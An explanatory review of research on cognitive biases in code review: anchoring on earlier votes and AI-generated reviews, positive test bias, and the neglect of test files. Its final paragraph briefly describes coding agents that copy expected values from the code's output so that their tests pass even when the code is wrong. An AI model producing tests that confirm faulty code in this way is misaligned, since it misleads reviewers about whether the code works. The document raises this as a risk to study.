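Experimenters could test whether an earlier verdict influences the next reviewer by showing everyone the same change, telling some reviewers that a colleague had approved it and others that a colleague had rejected it, and comparing their verdicts. The nearest experiments concern other judgements. In an experiment described in *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (2020), programmers saw a made-up score for how understandable a piece of code was. According to *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions* (2022),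 the score significantly shifted their own ratings. Estimates of working time are also easy to influence. *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers* (2018) mentions developers whose estimates moved strongly towards an arbitrary figure of two months, despite a warning.

Recent evidence suggests that a label can also affect ratings in code review itself. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), participants reviewed four pieces of code, three of them from experiments by Spadini and colleagues. The researchers randomly varied whether the code's author was a junior or a principal engineer and whether the author had used AI. The job title biased the ratings, but the statement about AI did not.

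Given these results, an earlier verdict probably has some influence on the next reviewer too. The influence may be smaller than for understandability or working time, because a reviewer can check whether code is faulty but can't look up how understandable it is. Nor would it always be a mistake, since a colleague's approval is some evidence that the code works and should make a reviewer a little more confident. Anchoring would mean giving the approval more weight than it deserves.

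### Votes that follow earlier votes

Project records show that reviewers tend to agree with those who voted before them. Thongtanunam and Hassan (2021), in *Review Dynamics and Their Impact on Software Quality*, studied 83,750 patches from the open-source projects OpenStack and Qt, where reviewers can vote for or against a patch and everyone can see the votes. A reviewer was more likely to vote for a patch if a larger share of the earlier votes were positive and if there were fewer earlier comments. Reviewers were also more likely to vote for patches from authors whose work they had often reviewed. Together, this visible information was more strongly associated with the vote than characteristics of the patch, such as the number of added lines.

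Some reviewers openly say they are following others. One wrote that they would give a patch a +2, the strongest approval, because a colleague had "already +1'd this patch".

But votes would tend to agree even if no reviewer saw anyone else's. Suppose that half of all patches are good, and that each reviewer independently approves 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. If the first reviewer approves a patch, it is probably good, and the second approves it 75% of the time. If the first rejects it, the second approves it only 37.5% of the time. The second vote appears to follow the first, although neither reviewer influenced the other. Thongtanunam and Hassan accounted for characteristics such as size, but project records don't measure how good each patch was.

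They also examined whether patches were more likely to have defects when reviewers voted in line with earlier votes. The association was significant, but weaker than those for the characteristics of the patch and the overall amount of reviewing. They conclude that teams shouldn't be too concerned about the effect on quality.

In *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores*, Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues (2021) found opposing votes on 15% to 37% of the patch revisions they studied in the same two projects. In 70% of the patches with opposing votes, the positive votes came before the negative ones, so an early approval doesn't stop everyone from objecting. Hirao and colleagues suggest that it may even prompt objections, because reviewers feel pressure to speak up before the patch goes in. The 70% is weak evidence for this, because if a patch gets two positive votes and one negative vote in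 random order, the first vote is positive two thirds of the time.

### Starting from an AI's review

Earlier comments on a change increasingly come from an AI reviewer, which can post a dozen before any person opens the files. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects the human review. In the study, 29 developers reviewed short Java or Python programs containing seeded issues. Some were bugs, but most were maintainability problems, such as duplicated code.

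The developers wrote some reviews from scratch. For others, they started from a review by GPT-4 and could keep, edit or delete its comments. The researchers also presented a "complete" review as automated, but they had written it themselves to cover every seeded issue and had ChatGPT reword it. The analysis covers 24 reviews of each kind.

| Final review | From scratch | From GPT-4's review | From the complete review |
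|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Seeded issues found (typical review) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on (all 24 reviews) | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time in minutes (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Total time in minutes (median) | 37 | 42 | 50 |
| Confidence from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the seeded issues on average. Reviewers who started from them typically finished with 50%, no more than those who had no help. If people and the model had missed issues independently, together they should have found about 71%. Tufano and colleagues infer that the supplied review biased reviewers, and that they barely looked for other issues as a result.

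This may be right, but GPT-4 may instead have mostly found the easy issues that people would have found anyway. Its help would then add little even to a reviewer who searched just as hard as before. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have to compare how often people found the issues GPT-4 had missed, with and without its review. The estimate is also imprecise. Based on the researchers' model, starting from GPT-4's review could have done anything from halving the odds of finding a seeded issue to doubling them.

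The extra issues in the reviews that started from GPT-4's review were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3. Their ratings averaged 2.2 for the seeded issues and 1.6 for GPT-4's additional ones, although the developers often disagreed. In one bug that GPT-4 missed, a number converter used base 8 instead of 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

### Where the reviewers looked

The experiment's best-known finding is that reviewers focused on the places that the automated review had marked. The evidence is that reviewers together commented on 23% fewer different lines when they started from GPT-4's review than when they started from scratch. Individual reviewers commented on about as many lines either way, but people who reviewed the same program chose more similar lines when they started from GPT-4's review.

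Some of this similarity follows from the design. Reviewers of the same program began with the same comments and on average kept 7.1 of GPT-4's 8.8 issues. Each comment they kept counted as a line they had covered, even if they had read the rest of the program carefully. The researchers didn't track eye movements, so they couldn't see which lines people had read and judged to be fine.

Reviewers who started from GPT-4's review reported almost five issues of their own on average, so *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) goes further than the data when it describes reviewers as looking only at the locations in the automated review. The experiment does suggest that two reviewers who begin with the same automated comments will produce more similar reviews, which matters to a team that assigns a second reviewer to catch what the first one missed.

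### Time and the quality of the AI

The automated reviews saved no time. Reviewers took about 14 minutes longer on average with them, though the difference wasn't statistically significant and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 time measurements. Reviewers had to read each comment, understand it and check it against the code. Even those given the complete review spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 for those who wrote everything themselves.

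Records from companies and open-source projects link automated review comments to slower pull requests. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many automated comments, but pull requests took longer on average to close. In *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), pull requests with more bot comments took longer to resolve, and the comments were less relevant on average. The longer times may be because difficult changes attract more comments and take longer to resolve. In a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company, reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), those who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests.

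GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the 42% figure is weak evidence about current tools. The complete review may be a better guide to how people respond to a strong review. Reviewers kept essentially all of its seeded issues and added more than five others on average, so they hadn't stopped looking. But that review missed none of the seeded issues. The experiment didn't include the more worrying case of a review that is right about nine problems but misses a serious tenth.

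### An AI's verdict on the whole change

Some AI reviewers also recommend whether to accept a change, which again raises the question of whether human reviewers anchor on a verdict. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people, about half of them working developers, to accept or reject nine small Python changes, each with a recommendation from GPT-4o. Participants sometimes saw only the recommendation, sometimes also its reasons, and sometimes further explanations attached to particular lines.

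| Shown to the participant | Agreed with the AI | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average time per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 68 of 102 (67%) | 3.41 | 164 seconds |
| Recommendation and reasons | 91 of 102 (89%) | 3.77 | 148 seconds |
| Recommendation, reasons and line-by-line explanations | 79 of 102 (77%) | 3.99 | 166 seconds |

Adding reasons to the recommendation significantly increased agreement. Agreement fell with the longer explanations, but the drop was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Gao and colleagues suggest that more detail gives reviewers more to object to. One participant, for instance, found the argument plausible but noticed that the recommendation contradicted it. Time did not differ significantly.

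The experiment can't show whether participants gave the AI too much weight. The recommendation always matched what the project had decided, so people who agreed with it may have reached the same answer on their own or learned something from the reasons. Nobody reviewed the changes without a recommendation, and nobody was given a wrong one to see whether they would follow it. A programming error also made some changes appear more often with one kind of explanation than another, which could account for part of the difference in agreement.

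### Reading the code before the comments

One remedy is to hide earlier comments until the reviewer has finished a first pass. The benefit should be greatest when a change has several reviewers. If two reviewers each find half of the defects independently, together they find 75%. If the second looks mainly where the first did, together they may find little more than 50%.

Spadini and colleagues argue against hiding earlier comments from later reviewers, because reviewers would waste time reporting the same bugs and the team would lose some of the shared knowledge that comes from open discussion. They are right that their results don't justify hiding comments, but the study had too few participants to rule out a benefit. Hiding comments permanently would also remove useful reminders, like the one about null values. Showing them after the first pass would keep the reminders, if the reviewer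 is willing to go back over the code. A checklist can also provide reminders, without the team having to wait for a colleague to comment.

The case for waiting is stronger with automated comments, because waiting doesn't interrupt a colleague's discussion and the AI's findings are still there when the reviewer finishes. Tufano and colleagues recommend using an automated review only as a further check after the manual one, though they didn't test this order and don't expect it to save time. Reviewing manually first also may not remove anchoring. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) explains that people can anchor on a starting point they worked out themselves. A reviewer who has just decided that a change is fine may dismiss a correct comment that points out a problem.

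In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025), ten developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar reviewed one pull request with an AI review supplied at the start and another with an assistant that only answered questions. Most preferred having the review at the start, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. One worried about getting "a bit colored" by the suggestions and missing something else. The researchers collected opinions and didn't count defects, so the study doesn't show whether the worry was justified.

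The same developer proposed a compromise in which the assistant first summarises what the code does, the reviewer looks for problems, and the reviewer then asks the assistant whether there are any more. The summary would give reviewers the context they want from an early AI review without directing them to particular bugs, although it can still lead them to believe that the code does what the summary describes. Another participant thought the tool would be more useful to authors before they submit a change. If the author has already dealt with the AI's comments, the reviewer doesn't need to see them.

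None of these arrangements has been tested in a controlled study. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* calls for experiments on how tools should present AI findings, including whether reviewers check them before acting on them. A direct test would give all reviewers the same AI review, which misses one serious defect in the code, and vary only whether they see the review before or after their own first pass.

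## Confirmation bias and the search for evidence that code works

A reviewer who hasn't seen comments may still start with an opinion, usually that the code works. This is often reasonable, because authors tend to try their code before submitting it. But confirmation bias can lead the reviewer to look for evidence that the code works and stop after finding some. Most research on this habit in software is about people who test programs by running them, and its main ideas come from a puzzle about three numbers.

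### A hidden rule about three numbers

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, the students wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and he told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. If the rule was wrong, he told them so and they carried on, for up to 45 minutes.

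One student had to work out a rule for sets of three numbers, which was that the numbers were in increasing order. She tried 8, 10, 12; 14, 16, 18; 20, 22, 24; and 1, 3, 5. All four sets fitted, so she announced that each number was two more than the last, which was wrong. She then tried 2, 6, 10 and 1, 50, 99, which also fitted, and wrongly announced that the middle number was the average of the other two. She offered much the same rule twice more in different words before she tried 1, 4, 9 and got the answer.

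Her first four sets fitted both her rule and Wason's, so they couldn't show her that the rules were different. She needed a set that broke her rule but still fitted his, such as 1, 4, 9. A set that broke both, such as 6, 4, 2, would not have helped, because she would have expected it not to fit.

Only 6 of the 29 students were right the first time they announced a rule. The six had tried an average of 8 sets, compared with 3.7 for the 22 who were wrong, and many more sets that conflicted with their earlier ideas. Ten of the 22 gave the correct rule on their second attempt, so being told they were wrong seems to have helped. A reviewer who approves a bug usually gets no such correction until the bug causes trouble.

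### When it makes sense to test the expected case

According to *Reasoning, Biases and Dual Processes*, a retrospective on the experiment, Wason made strong claims about bias and irrationality. *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) argues that the students' approach is often sensible. Klayman and Ha call it the positive test strategy, which means testing cases that should have a property if the hypothesis is right. Whether this can expose a mistake depends on how the guessed rule relates to the real one. The table shows the possibilities for someone who guesses "increasing by two".

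| True rule | Relation of the guess to the truth | Can a set that fits the guess expose the mistake? | Can a set that breaks the guess expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Too narrow | No | Yes |
| Three even numbers | Partly overlapping | Yes | Yes |
| Consecutive even numbers | Too broad | Yes | No |
| Decreasing numbers | Nothing in common | Yes | Yes |
| Increasing by two | Identical | No mistake to expose | No mistake to expose |

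Wason's task is an example of the first row, where positive tests never expose the mistake. People usually don't know which row applies to them, but Klayman and Ha show that positive tests are the better choice when the property is rare and the guess covers about as many cases as actually have it. Both conditions are common.

Suppose 10 people in 1,000 have a disease, and a doctor's rule picks out 10 people but is right about only 6. The rule wrongly includes 4 people and misses 4 others. Examining someone the rule includes (a positive test) exposes a mistake 40% of the time (4 in 10), while examining someone it excludes does so only 0.4% of the time (4 in 990). In general, when a rule picks out as many cases as have the property, and p is the share of cases that have it, positive tests are (1 − p)/p times as likely to expose a mistake. That is 99 times here, and more than once whenever p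 is below one half. In Wason's task, about a sixth of all sets are in increasing order, so the property is fairly rare. But very few of those sets increase by exactly two, so the guess covers far fewer sets than the true rule.

Klayman and Ha also describe a version of the task by Tweney and colleagues that many more people solved. Instead of answering yes or no, the experimenters called sets that fitted the rule "DAX" and all others "MED". Participants treated these as two rules to discover and looked for examples of both. They used even fewer negative tests than usual, but positive tests of the MED rule gave them the information they would otherwise have missed.

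### A leap-year function

Suppose a pull request adds a function called isLeapYear that returns true if the year is divisible by 4 and false otherwise. The reviewer mentally tries 2024 and 2023 and gets true and false, which are both correct. The second test may feel more demanding, but the function can't fail it, because every leap year is divisible by 4. The function fails for 1900, which is divisible by 4 but was not a leap year, because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400.

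The first version is too broad, so only a year that it accepts can expose the bug. If the author changes the function to reject every year divisible by 100, it becomes too narrow. Every year it accepts is then a leap year, but it wrongly rejects 2000. A reviewer who found the first bug by trying accepted years would never find the second one that way.

Trying more years at random wouldn't help much either, because in each 400-year cycle the first version gives the wrong answer for only three years and the second for only one. Klayman and Ha advise testing the cases most likely to prove the hypothesis wrong, whichever kind they are. For this function, these are the years divisible by 100. A reviewer could also replace the hypothesis "this works" with "this fails for some kind of year". Looking for failures is then a positive test too, much like looking for MED sets.

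The comparison with Wason's task is imperfect. His students couldn't see the rule, whereas a reviewer can read the function's condition and ask what it leaves out. But nobody tells the reviewer whether an output is correct. Someone who doesn't know the rule about years divisible by 100 could try 1900, get true and be satisfied. A missed bug therefore isn't enough to show confirmation bias, because the reviewer may have lacked the knowledge to spot it.

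### What testers choose to test

*Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reports two experiments in which people with varying expertise tested software against its specification. Participants tended to test only what the specification said the software should do. Greater expertise and more complete specifications only partly reduced this tendency.

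Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994), in *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, varied whether the program contained errors. They found positive test bias in every condition, and in some cases the errors made it stronger. In a second study, testers thought aloud, and their comments suggested that the specification shaped the hypotheses they tested. The description of a change may similarly shape what a reviewer checks, if the reviewer knows the change mainly from that description.

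*Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* (Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues, 2005), a review of the group's earlier work, gives the best-known figure: testers ran about four times as many tests designed to show that the program worked as tests that challenged it. Skilled computer scientists who had no specification made up their own to test against, and still showed the bias. Despite the review's title, the advanced testers in the two 1994 papers were senior and graduate students, so those experiments provide little evidence about people with long careers in testing.

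A ratio of four to one isn't necessarily a mistake, because someone has to check that the program does what it should. Comparing the tests people write with the tests they could have written is more informative. Researchers in Oulu, Finland, did this with 42 master's students, who designed tests for a music application from its written requirements. The researchers called a test consistent if it checked something the requirements stated, including how to handle a particular invalid input, and inconsistent if it checked something the requirements left open. For example, if the requirements say only that a phone number field accepts digits, a test of whether it also accepts a plus sign is inconsistent.

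The researchers listed 18 possible consistent tests and 50 inconsistent ones. Every student covered a larger share of the consistent tests, although their lectures had encouraged them to think of inconsistent ones. Half of the students had 30 minutes and half had 60. The 60-minute group wrote 21 more consistent tests in total, but only two more inconsistent ones.

The students didn't run their tests, so the experiment can't show how many bugs their choices would have caused them to miss. Causevic and colleagues provide some evidence from an experiment in industry, in which negative tests were more likely to detect defects than positive ones.

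The Oulu experiment found no significant effect of time pressure on the bias. Salman, Turhan and colleagues repeated it three times and analysed all four experiments together in *Confirmation bias and time pressure* (2023). Time pressure significantly increased the bias in the combined results, although results differed between sites. A rushed reviewer may therefore also check mainly the stated behaviour, but the participants were designing tests, not reviewing code.

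AI tools may show the same bias. *A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM* presents preliminary evidence that ChatGPT, running a version of GPT-4, also favoured tests consistent with the specification. It proposes using several AI agents to counter the bias, but this remedy is untested. Newer models may behave differently.

### Reasoning skill and defects

Gül Çalikli and Ayşe Bener measured developers' confirmation bias with psychological puzzles and compared the results with defects in the developers' code. One puzzle was Wason's number task. The others were based on his selection task, which uses cards with a letter on one side and a number on the other. Four cards show D, K, 3 and 7, and the participant chooses which to turn over to check the rule that every card with a D has a 3 on the back. The answer is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the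 rule. Turning over the 3 can't reveal a violation, but people often choose it, either to confirm the rule or because the rule mentions a 3.

Çalikli and Bener (2010), in *Empirical analyses of the factors affecting confirmation bias*, tested 36 employees of a large telecommunications company and 28 graduate students. The written part of the test had 22 questions: eight abstract, six about everyday situations and eight about software. Experience in development or testing made no difference to bias, but people who were strong in logical reasoning and hypothesis testing showed less of it. Çalikli, Arslan and Bener (2010), in *Confirmation Bias in Software Development and Testing*, reported the same pattern among 88 people, including employees of three smaller companies, and found no effect of company size. The two samples probably overlap, so the second result is not fully independent of the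 first.

Çalikli and Bener (2015), in *Empirical Analysis of Factors Affecting Confirmation Bias Levels of Software Engineers*, again found low bias among people with these reasoning skills. But the puzzles used to measure bias also test reasoning, so people who reason well should score well whether or not they check code differently. The researchers recommend training in reasoning, although their comparisons only weakly support this because they didn't assign some developers to training and then check whether those developers produced or missed fewer bugs.

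The apparent disagreement about experience may also arise because researchers measured bias in different ways. Leventhal and colleagues looked at the tests people ran on programs and found that expertise helped somewhat, while Çalikli and Bener mostly used puzzles. Someone can learn from experience which inputs tend to break software without getting better at card puzzles.

Both 2010 papers report a correlation between developers' confirmation bias and how prone their code was to defects. In *Influence of confirmation biases of developers on software quality*, Çalikli and Bener (2013) then used bias scores to predict which parts of five software projects contained defects, four from a telecommunications company and one from a business software company. The predictions were about as good as those based only on properties of the code, such as its complexity, or only on how much the code had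 changed.

This suggests that the scores contain useful information, but not that bias caused the defects. A score could just identify developers who worked on difficult parts of a project or had weaker general reasoning skills. The scores also describe the people who wrote the code, so they don't show whether a reviewer with the same score would miss more bugs in someone else's work.

### From testing to review

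Confirmation bias is harder to study in review than in testing. Testers leave a list of the inputs they tried, which researchers can sort and count. Reviewers usually don't record the inputs they work through in their heads. A researcher who reads the approval of a leap-year function can't tell whether the reviewer considered only 2024 or also 1900, which is divisible by 4 but wasn't a leap year. Asking reviewers to think aloud would reveal some of these inputs, but it might also make reviewers more careful than usual.

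Some observations described earlier are consistent with confirmation bias. One reviewer approved a change because it matched their expectations, and another trusted the automated tests for very large pull requests. Both may also have been using limited time sensibly. In an experiment, an author's job title shifted reviewers' ratings, but the title may have changed the standard they applied rather than their search for evidence.

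A more direct experiment would give reviewers the same code with different reasons to believe it works. For the leap-year function, some reviewers could read a neutral description, while others read that the author was confident the function handled every year. If fewer people in the second group found the bug, the stated confidence would be the likely cause. A third group could see a passing test run. Passing tests, like a colleague's approval, deserve some weight, but it would be worrying if tests for 2023 and 2024 made reviewers less likely to find the bug for 1900, which those tests don't cover.

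*Cognitive Biases in Software Development*, a two-part field study by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, examined how often biases occurred in developers' everyday work and how they affected what developers did next. A bias can lead a developer to take a wrong course and later have to backtrack. Researchers can observe this during programming, but a reviewer who wrongly approves a change may have nothing to undo that day. Field observation is therefore likely to miss many of the effects of bias in review.

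### Prototypes meant to reduce bias

Jetzen and colleagues designed remedies for confirmation bias and decision fatigue and built them into a mock-up based on Gerrit, a web-based review tool. Some of the remedies concern code authors, who may reject harsh feedback to protect their self-esteem. One of these gives reviewers advice on constructive criticism and a template for stating the problem, why it matters and what to do about it.

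Another remedy is meant for reviewers who, under time pressure, might try to validate the existing code instead of judging it objectively. The first version was a form with several empty fields, intended to make reviewers think of more than one solution. Participants suggested only one, and some felt overwhelmed. In the next version, the researchers replaced the form with a quick search for solutions and code examples. Even if the form had worked, thinking of other ways to write isLeapYear is different from looking for a year for which it returns the wrong result.

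The prototype also includes a guide that takes reviewers through the author's explanations before the review starts. Everyone followed it to the end without skipping a change, which is useful if tired reviewers tend to skip code. But the researchers noted after the first test that the guide could bias reviewers' comments. Reading the author's reasons why each change is right may make reviewers more confident in the code before they have checked it.

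Only eight people took part in the tests, three in the two early rounds and five in the final one. Those five gave the tools mostly positive ratings on qualities such as attractiveness, efficiency and novelty. Jetzen and colleagues interpret the feedback as a sign that the template helps prevent confirmation bias. However, they didn't measure bias or count the defects that participants found, so the results show that developers might accept such tools but not whether the tools improve reviews.

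Salman and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy for testing: automate the tests of stated behaviour and have people concentrate on what the specification leaves open. A review team could divide its work the same way. Automated tests would check that isLeapYear accepts 2024 and rejects 2023, and the reviewer would look for a year that the code's author hadn't considered.

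## Test files and reviewing tests first

A reviewer who relies on automated tests to check the stated behaviour needs those tests to be right. A test is code that runs the production code (the code that users run) with chosen inputs and compares the results with the values its author expects. The line that makes the comparison is called an assertion. A wrong assertion can let a bug through or raise a false alarm, so tests need review too, but reviewers discuss them less than production code.

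### How often reviewers comment on tests

*When Testing Meets Code Review* (Spadini and colleagues, 2018) counted which files received comments in Eclipse, OpenStack and Qt, three open-source projects that used the review tool Gerrit. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the count for six large projects on GitHub. Both studies left out reviews without comments.

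| Share of files with a comment | Gerrit, 2018 | GitHub, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Production files, in changes to both kinds | 43% | 36% |
| Test files, in changes to both kinds | 29% | 27% |
| Production files, in changes without tests | 44% | 39% |
| Test files, in changes to tests only | 48% | 38% |

When a change contained both kinds of file, the odds of getting a comment on Gerrit were 1.90 times as high for a production file as for a test file. The 2018 paper describes test files as almost two times less likely to be discussed, which again treats odds as probabilities. A production file was about 1.5 times as likely as a test file to get a comment on Gerrit, and about 1.3 times as likely on GitHub. The GitHub projects varied widely. In TensorFlow, test files were slightly more likely than production files to get comments, while in VS Code only 236 of 24,796 review comments were on test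 files.

Most tests come late in the alphabetical list, which could account for some of the gap. The model that Fregnan and colleagues fitted to Java pull requests separates the effect of position from the effect of being a test file. Its coefficient for test files is -0.707, so the odds of getting any comment are about half as high for a test file as for an otherwise comparable production file at the same relative position (e^-0.707 ≈ 0.49). This difference is bigger than the one between the top and the bottom of the list. The coefficient for the number of comments corresponds to a further decrease of about 35%.

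### What reviewers say about it

For the 2018 study, Spadini also interviewed 12 developers, whose answers appear in the thesis *Supporting Quality In Test Code For Higher Quality Software Systems* (2021). One said that the manager would call about a bug in production but not about a bug in a test. Several admitted that they sometimes don't read the tests, because seeing that the change includes some is enough for them. One of them added, "maybe we trust too much sometimes".

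Test files are also hard to review for practical reasons. They are often long and entirely new, so the reviewer has no old version to compare them with. Review tools make it hard to move between a test and the code it exercises. Some of the developers download the whole change and open it in their own programming environment to get around this.

Automated testing may add to the neglect of test files. Sun and colleagues found that the typical share of test files with comments fell in Pandas and Spark after the projects adopted GitHub Actions, which can run tests automatically on every pull request. Across all six projects studied, however, they found no significant shift towards production code (p = 0.54) until they excluded VS Code as an outlier. Many projects that adopted GitHub Actions had already used another service to run their tests, so adoption doesn't always mark when reviewers could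 start relying on automatic results.

### Less scrutiny or fewer problems

Reviewers may comment less on tests because tests have fewer problems. But when a change contains only tests, reviewers comment on them about as often as on production code, which is evidence against this explanation. They seem to find plenty to comment on when no production code competes for their attention. Test-only changes may be unusual, though, and the comparison also depends on the size of the changes, because the counts exclude reviews without comments and so a review of a single file always scores 100%.

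In 2018, Spadini and colleagues ranked nine characteristics of a file by how well each predicted bugs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the amount of recent change scored 0.753, while whether the file was a test came last at 0.085. They concluded that tests deserve as much care as production code.

This conclusion is doubtful because they identified bugs by searching for commits whose messages mentioned a fix. As in the study of latent bugs by Rahman and colleagues, a sound test that developers added along with a fix could count as defective. *Back to the Future!* (2023) shows how common such tests are: only 23% of the tests linked to a set of known bugs could have detected them beforehand, and developers had written or changed many of the others in response to the bug. By contrast, *On the Distribution of "Simple Stupid Bugs" in Unit Test Files* (Peruma, 2021), which looked at bugs confined to a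 single statement, found them more frequent in production files than in test files.

Tests have bugs too. Sun and colleagues cite work by Vahabzadeh and others, who found that 47% of the projects they examined had reported and fixed bugs in their test code. *Efficient Black-Box Fault Localization for System-Level Test Code Using Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study of five automotive control units in which faulty tests or test specifications caused 27% to 53% of test failures. These failures waste time, but people notice them, whereas a count of failures can't include tests that pass when they should fail.

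Production code may well have more bugs per file than test code, but that doesn't show that reviewers find the bugs in tests. An experiment can check whether they do by giving every reviewer the same faulty tests.

### Reading the tests first

Some developers recommend reading the changed tests before the changed production code, arguing that tests show what the code is for and how other code will use it. *Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini, Palomba and colleagues, 2019) evaluates this practice in an experiment.

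The 92 participants, most with at least two years of professional experience, each reviewed one or two changes to a small open-source Java project. The first change contained four bugs and two maintainability problems, such as misleading names or documentation, and the second five bugs and three maintainability problems. The researchers had seeded nearly all the defects. For each review, they randomly chose whether the tool opened on the tests or on the production code, and the participant clicked a button to see the other part. In a third version, the participant saw only the production code. Participants had no time limit.

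| Average per review | Tests first | Production code first | Production code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs found in tests | 40% | 17% | – |
| Maintainability problems found in tests | 18% | 13% | – |
| Bugs found in production code | 28% | 33% | 28% |
| Maintainability problems found in production code | 8% | 21% | 18% |
| Time | 7 min 11 s | 6 min 27 s | 5 min 29 s |

Reviewers who started with the tests found significantly more of the bugs in them and significantly fewer of the maintainability problems in production code (p < 0.01 for both). The bugs in the tests were the same for everyone, so the low figure of 17% shows that reviewers who come to the tests second overlook many bugs they could have found. Less scrutiny therefore probably explains at least some of the lack of comments on test files in project records.

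The two groups' rates of finding production bugs, 28% and 33%, didn't differ significantly, but with about 60 reviews in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real drop of ten percentage points from reading tests first. The number of reviews is also uncertain, because the paper gives it as 154 in the text, but its breakdown by group adds up to 183. The usual summary is that reading tests first doesn't reduce the number of production bugs found, and Bacchelli's talk *Code review effectiveness* describes the two groups as equally likely to find them.

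Bacchelli's slides also describe reviewers who read tests first as 250% more likely to find the test bug. That figure comes from the paper's odds ratio of 3.49, although the published coefficient of 1.18 gives 3.25. Based on the shares in the table, these reviewers were about 135% more likely to find a given bug in the tests.

The drop in maintainability problems found is less certain than it looks from its p-value. In the researchers' model, the odds of finding such a problem in production code were about 94% lower in the second change than in the first. Most of the successful detections must therefore have come from the first change, which had only two maintainability problems. An effect that depends on one or two seeded problems may not hold for others.

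### A fixed budget of attention

One explanation for the trade-off is that reviewers have a roughly fixed amount of attention for a change and give most of it to whatever they read first. Putting the tests first would then improve the review of the tests but worsen that of the production code.

The recorded times only partly fit a fixed budget. Reviews of both kinds of code took longer than reviews of production code alone, by 58 seconds with production code first and 1 minute 42 seconds with tests first, though none of the time differences was significant. With a strictly fixed budget, they would have taken no longer. People who saw only production code also found slightly fewer bugs and maintainability problems in it than those who read it first and then had tests to review. With a fixed budget, they should have done best on it, because they had nothing else to read.

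It looks more as if reviewers fully reviewed whatever came first, then looked briefly at the rest. If people who started with production code spent as long on it as those who saw only production code, they had about a minute left for the tests, which would explain why they found so few of the bugs there. The paper reports only total times, so we don't know how reviewers divided them. Spadini and colleagues also couldn't rule out that some participants never clicked the button to see the second part, although they got very similar results when they counted only the code each participant had displayed.

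A budget also doesn't explain why detection of maintainability problems fell more than detection of bugs. Reviewers in a hurry may give up on the less serious problems first. The tests may also have helped them find production bugs by showing what the code should do, which would have made up for the shorter reading time. Both explanations are guesses, and the difference could be due to chance because there were few maintainability problems.

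### Who starts with the tests

In a survey of 103 developers, 18% said they always or almost always start with the tests and 40% said they never or almost never do. Some start with production code when they are familiar with it and with tests when they aren't. Others pointed out that starting with the tests only works if the tests are good. Of those who don't start with the tests, 35% said they follow the order in their review tool, so changing the default order might change their habits without having to persuade them.

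Sun and colleagues tried to infer the order in which reviewers read files from their comments. In 74% of the GitHub pull requests that changed both test and production code, the first comment was on a production file, which they interpret as a sign that reviewers look at production code first. But in their larger sample of such pull requests, about 76% of all comments were on production files. The 74% figure is weak evidence of reading order, because the first comment was no more likely than any other to be on production code.

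### A test that repeats the mistake

Suppose an online shop offers free shipping on orders of €50 or more and charges €5 for shipping on smaller ones. The author of a change misreads the rule as "more than €50" and writes a function that charges €5 unless the total is greater than 50. The author then writes a test with three assertions.

| Order total | Correct charge | Charge in the code | Charge expected in the test |
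|---|---|---|---|
| €49 | €5 | €5 | €5 |
| €50 | €0 | €5 | €5 |
| €51 | €0 | €0 | €0 |

The test passes, although the second row is wrong. It looks thorough because it covers the boundary where such bugs usually occur. It would also satisfy a reviewer who asks whether changing the code would make the test fail. If a colleague later corrects the function, the test will fail, and the colleague may conclude that the correction was wrong.

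*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) uses the term "silent horror" for bugs that let tests pass while the production code is or may be wrong, and identifies faulty assertions as their main cause. One developer Spadini interviewed explained how they arise, complaining that authors usually test "what they implemented and not what they should have implemented". This goes beyond positive test bias because the author did test the critical case but expected the wrong result.

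If the author had understood the rule but typed the wrong symbol, the assertion for €50 would have failed. But the test can't catch a misunderstanding that the author brings to both files. Suppose people misread a rule like this one time in ten. If one person writes both the code and the test, the misreading gets past the test in 10% of changes. If a second person writes the test from the original rule, and the two people's errors are independent, both misread it in only 1% of changes. The real benefit is smaller, because an ambiguous rule is likely to mislead both people.

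The same applies to coding agents. An agent that writes code and tests from the same instructions can misread them and repeat the mistake in both. An agent that writes tests for finished code can also copy the expected values from the code's output, so the tests pass even if the code is wrong. How often this happens is unclear, since only 9% of the studies covered by *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* report bugs in tests. Still, a passing test is weaker evidence that the code is correct when the same author wrote both.

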